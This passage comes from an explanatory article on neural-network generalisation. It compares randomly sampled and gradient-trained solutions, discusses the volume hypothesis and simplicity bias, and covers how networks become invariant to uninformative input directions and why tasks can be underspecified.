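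Earlier work offers a reason why random weights might generalise. According to *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026), Valle-Pérez and colleagues found in 2019 that many settings of the weights produce the same function, and that some functions occur many orders of magnitude more often than others. The probability of a function falls roughly exponentially as its shortest description gets longer. If each extra bit halves the probability, a function that takes 20 more bits to describe is about a million times rarer. Mingard and colleagues reported a similar pattern in 2025, and found that networks in a "chaotic" regime have a weaker bias toward simple functions and generalise worse.

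Other researchers disagreed about how well guess and check generalises. Peleg and Hein reported in 2024 that it generalises worse than gradient descent, and attributed the earlier result to the choice of starting weights and loss normalisation. Yang and colleagues used larger datasets and a method from molecular physics, and found that typical solutions often generalise at least as well as trained ones.

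Pakman and colleagues suspected that the number of training examples explained the disagreement. Guessing weights doesn't work with hundreds of examples in ten classes, so they estimated how many settings of the weights produce each combination of training and test accuracy. To make this feasible, they allowed each weight to be only 1 or −1. Their program flips a few weights at a time and increasingly avoids combinations of accuracies it has already visited. Once it visits all combinations about equally often, the strength of avoidance each one needed shows how common it is.

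The table gives test accuracies for the smallest of their three networks. "Typical" is the most common test accuracy among networks that fit every training example, and "trained" is the average for networks trained with the Adam optimiser on all the examples at once.

| Training examples | MNIST, typical | MNIST, trained | Fashion-MNIST, typical | Fashion-MNIST, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
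| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

As the training set grows from 30 to 600 examples, the accuracy gap between the trained network and the typical one narrows from 30 to 14 percentage points on MNIST and from 27 to 9 on Fashion-MNIST. Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture's preferences become more important as data accumulate. The trend is less clear in the ratio of error rates. On MNIST, the typical network makes 1.7 times as many errors as the trained one with 30 examples and 2.2 times as many with 600, so by this measure the advantage of training grows. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio shrinks from 1.7 to 1.4. Six hundred examples are only a hundredth of the full MNIST training set, and networks with two-valued weights may behave differently from ordinary ones.

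Theoretical results are also mixed. In matrix factorisation, a standard test case for theories of neural networks, guess and check provably generalises worse as the network gets wider and better as it gets deeper. In this setting at least, gradient descent has an advantage that volume cannot explain.

More data also change which solutions have a large volume. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) describes solutions that generalise well but occupy little volume when the training set is small, so a random search is unlikely to find them. Pakman and colleagues object that volume alone cannot be the basic explanation for good generalisation, because whether a solution generalises well depends on the test data. They regard the large volume of good solutions as a consequence of simplicity bias.

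### What the explanations predict about ignored directions

The studies of volume measured accuracy and did not test which input directions the sampled networks ignored. For a linear classifier, we can work this out. In the dataset with one useful direction and 99 noisy ones, the classifier can tilt only so far toward the noise before it mislabels a training point. The noise weights within this limit form a 99-dimensional region. Shrinking such a region by 5% in every direction leaves less than 1% of its volume, so nearly all of the volume lies close to the surface. A randomly chosen solution would therefore tilt almost as far toward the noise as the data allow.

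The trained logistic regression was about ten times as invariant to noise as a classifier tilted that far, so in this simple case volume cannot be the reason. Nobody has made the same comparison for ten-layer networks.

The two-feature experiment separates the explanations less clearly. For a linear classifier to use the first feature, its other 99 weights must be small enough not to outweigh it, and the maximum size of each is proportional to ε. Halving ε therefore divides the volume of such solutions by 2⁹⁹, while the volume of the alternating solutions barely changes. So the volume hypothesis also predicts an abrupt switch, though finding the threshold would require estimating both volumes.

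*The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape*, a forum post, describes training by gradient descent as a greedy search that takes whichever step immediately improves the loss. Such a search initially favors the second feature. Its average is −10 for "plus" and 0 for "minus", so a single threshold on it can label 58% of points correctly. In a linear classifier whose weights start at zero, the first gradient step gives this feature 25 times as much weight as the first feature at ε = 0.2, and 10 times as much at ε = 0.5. A greedy search could therefore explain why the network uses the second feature at small ε. At ε = 1, however, the second feature still gets five times as much weight, but the network ends up using the first.

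Architecture is another possible explanation. Neural anisotropy directions show that convolutional networks favour some directions even before training. A preference for particular directions cannot explain the results in fully connected networks on randomly rotated data, but architecture can also favour particular shapes of function. Teney (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias*, replaced the ReLU with activation functions learned for each dataset. The learned functions improved generalisation on tasks chosen because they seemed to require sharp transitions, including regression and algorithmic tasks. The strength of simplicity bias therefore depends partly on the choice of activation function.

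Random sampling and gradient descent give similar predictions for input directions in which the training data do not vary. In a fully connected network, a randomly sampled solution responds randomly to changes along these directions, so it is not exactly invariant to them. The same is true of a trained solution, because gradient descent does not change the initial weights along these directions.

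### Invariance as a consequence of simplicity

A function that ignores a direction usually has a shorter description than one that responds to it, so a preference for simple functions would produce invariance to non-discriminative directions without a separate bias. The same preference would also make networks ignore useful but complicated features, as Shah and colleagues observed. A bias toward ignoring only non-discriminative directions would not have this effect.

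The size of the weights a solution needs fits both experiments better than its number of linear pieces, because it depends on a feature's size as well as on the shape of the boundary. At small ε, the network learned eleven boundaries instead of one and was still almost invariant to the feature it did not use, so counting pieces misses the relevant kind of simplicity. By the weight-based measure, once the first feature gives every training point a sufficient score, responding to a second adds weight unnecessarily, whether or not the second feature carries information about the label.

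This suggests that invariance is a by-product of a preference for functions that need only small weights. The evidence is limited, since the calculation of how large the weights must be covers only networks with one hidden layer on two synthetic datasets. The ten-layer network also responded more to noise than the logistic regression did, so training does not always get close to the solution with the smallest weights.

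### Equal accuracy with different invariances

A task is underspecified when several models do equally well on the available test data but behave differently on other inputs. A network trained at ε = 0.1 uses the alternating pattern, which still identifies every label in data with ε = 1. It can therefore score 100% on that data, as can a network trained at ε = 1 that uses the flat boundary. Moving a "plus" point 10 units along the second feature changes only the label given by the network trained at ε = 0.1, and reversing the sign of the first feature changes only the label given by the other network.

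The networks that Shah and colleagues trained with and without the linear feature also both reached 100% accuracy. If that feature stopped predicting the label, the networks trained with it would fall to chance accuracy, while those trained without it would be unaffected. Even a linear classifier can be underspecified. The typical random solution described above is only a tenth as invariant to noise as the logistic regression, but it would label about 99.99% of new points correctly, which is almost the same accuracy.

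In the two-feature experiment, networks with different random seeds learned the same solution, even though test accuracy did not distinguish it from other solutions. The learning algorithm, rather than chance, therefore determined which solution they learned. Identifying that solution requires measuring margins, shuffling features or testing the network on data in which the features disagree.
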